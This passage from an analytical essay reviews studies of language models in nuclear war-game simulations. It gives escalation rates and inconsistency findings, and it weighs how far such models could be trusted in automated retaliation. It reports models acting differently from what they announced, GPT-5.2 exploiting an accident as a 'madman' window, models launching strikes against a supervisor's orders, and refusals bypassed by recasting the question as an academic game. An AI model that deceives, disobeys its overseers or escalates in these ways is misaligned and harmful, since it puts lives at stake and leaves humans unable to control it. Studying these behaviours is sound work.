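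Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. At the nuclear levels there was also a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would turn the chosen action into a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

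At least one side escalated as far as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack in 76 per cent. This table shows each model's results as a share of the 14 sides it played.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of all-out nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
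| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two accidents) |

The 95 per cent figure may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It includes any action at or above limited nuclear use on Payne's scale, and two of the options above that level are only threats or warnings. Payne mentions three occasions when a model threatened all-out attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these came from three different games with no nuclear use, the models would still have used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games.

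Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. After an action at any nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly.

### Why the models escalated

Longer games could explain much of the gap between these figures and the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons. Each human team made one decision in the second crisis, whereas Payne's games with a deadline lasted about 11 turns on average, with both sides deciding each time. If each side had a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 87 per cent of 11-turn games.

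The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. But a threat of all-out attack earned no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne suggests that the models' training may explain why they never made concessions, or that they may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a side that conceded would usually lose territory.

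Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, both players were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". In another scenario, players were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

But the rules can't explain everything, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one open-ended game, neither side did more than hint at nuclear use in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the stakes may also have mattered. Either way, the model's restraint in slow crises did not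 last in more urgent ones, and few crises are as urgent as a nuclear warning.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such simulations should not be treated as war games. War games exist to study human judgement, they write, whereas a game played by language models provides data on language models. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on this material would give a distorted picture of how leaders behave in private.

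This is a strong objection to using the models to predict what people would do. It applies, for example, to a Heritage Foundation (2026) study, which ran AI simulations after a 15-person exercise on a nuclear conflict between the United States and China. The study concluded, among other things, that nuclear use in the region "would not automatically spiral". The simulations were based on the exercise's findings, so they add little independent support for that conclusion.

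The objection is much weaker when a government is considering giving a language model authority to launch, because that government needs data on how language models behave. Panda and Reddie may also be right that models escalate because they were trained on too much Cold War strategy, but that would not make the behaviour any safer.

### The same model in a different test

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got much calmer results from a different kind of test. They wrote 151 short scenarios, including 76 about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. They varied which country the model was advising and some of the wording, and gave each model every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

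In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Unlike Payne's experiment, these scenarios had no opponent, no score and no second turn.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. If it had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games. In Payne's deadline games it used them every time. Repeated decisions alone therefore can't explain the difference, and the scoring, the opponent or the deadline must have changed its choices a great deal. Neither result can be taken as GPT-5.2's general behaviour in a nuclear crisis.

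The models were also inconsistent within the same test. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and a non-nuclear option on others. Jensen and colleagues had shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation, so an owner could make a model's answers more repeatable, though they could still depend on details that should not matter.

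In otherwise identical situations, the models picked a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and a model advising China sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about eight percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2.

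A model's advice on nuclear use can depend on the language it reasons in and how the question is framed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed country in an invented dispute, where a launch would eliminate the opponent and end the game. They report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

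That last result would worry an owner about both deterrence and safety. A model that might refuse a real order to retaliate is a weak deterrent, and its refusal is also a weak safeguard if rewording the question removes it. An intruder would not need to forge a missile warning if changing a few sentences in the model's instructions had the same effect.

### Fixed triggers and discretion

These games are weak evidence about how a machine with a fixed trigger condition would behave. Reputation was not an input to Perimeter's sensors, and Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would only send responses chosen in peacetime. Such a system could fire wrongly because of bad data, a bad match or a badly written rule, and the record of false alarms is better evidence about those failures than games between chatbots.

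However, a government might be tempted to give the machine some discretion, because fixed rules handle unexpected situations badly. A system that follows fixed rules cannot distinguish a terrorist's bomb from an enemy's, or take account of a ceasefire that has just been agreed. A language model could use the ceasefire announcement, and consider who had a motive to set off the bomb, to choose a limited reply, which is the kind of judgement that the simulations test.

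The simulations suggest that this remedy would weaken the deterrent by making the response less certain. Suppose a system works 95 per cent of the time, but the model controlling it orders retaliation in only three out of five cases that look the same to the attacker. The chance of retaliation falls to 57 per cent, below both the 70 per cent needed to deter the frightened state and the 60 per cent that state faced without the machine. The three-in-five figure is invented, and the studies did not test what a model would do after the leaders were dead, because they cast the models as leaders or their advisers.

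A machine with discretion could also undermine its owner's signals. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when it chose low-level actions, but when it chose more extreme ones it went further than it had announced in at least 60 per cent of cases. This helped it to win games, but a government trying to keep a war limited needs the enemy to believe it when it says a strike will be the last.

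Some models tried to exploit accidents. After one accidental escalation, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it now had a "madman" window, because its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A human leader whose missile was launched by accident would have strong reason to contact the opponent and explain the mistake.

Language models may also disobey orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which models launched nuclear strikes in simulations against a supervisor's orders. If a model behaved this way, its owner could not override it with an instruction and would need a physical means of cutting it off from the weapons.

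Language models are more likely to advise on nuclear decisions than to make them, so the human war game is relevant here too. Its most aggressive teams were those that felt sure their cyber-weapon would work. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that current AI is designed to make users feel confident in its output, and that false data could therefore create "misplaced certainty". If hackers fed false data to a president's AI adviser, the president might order a launch with more confidence than the evidence justified.
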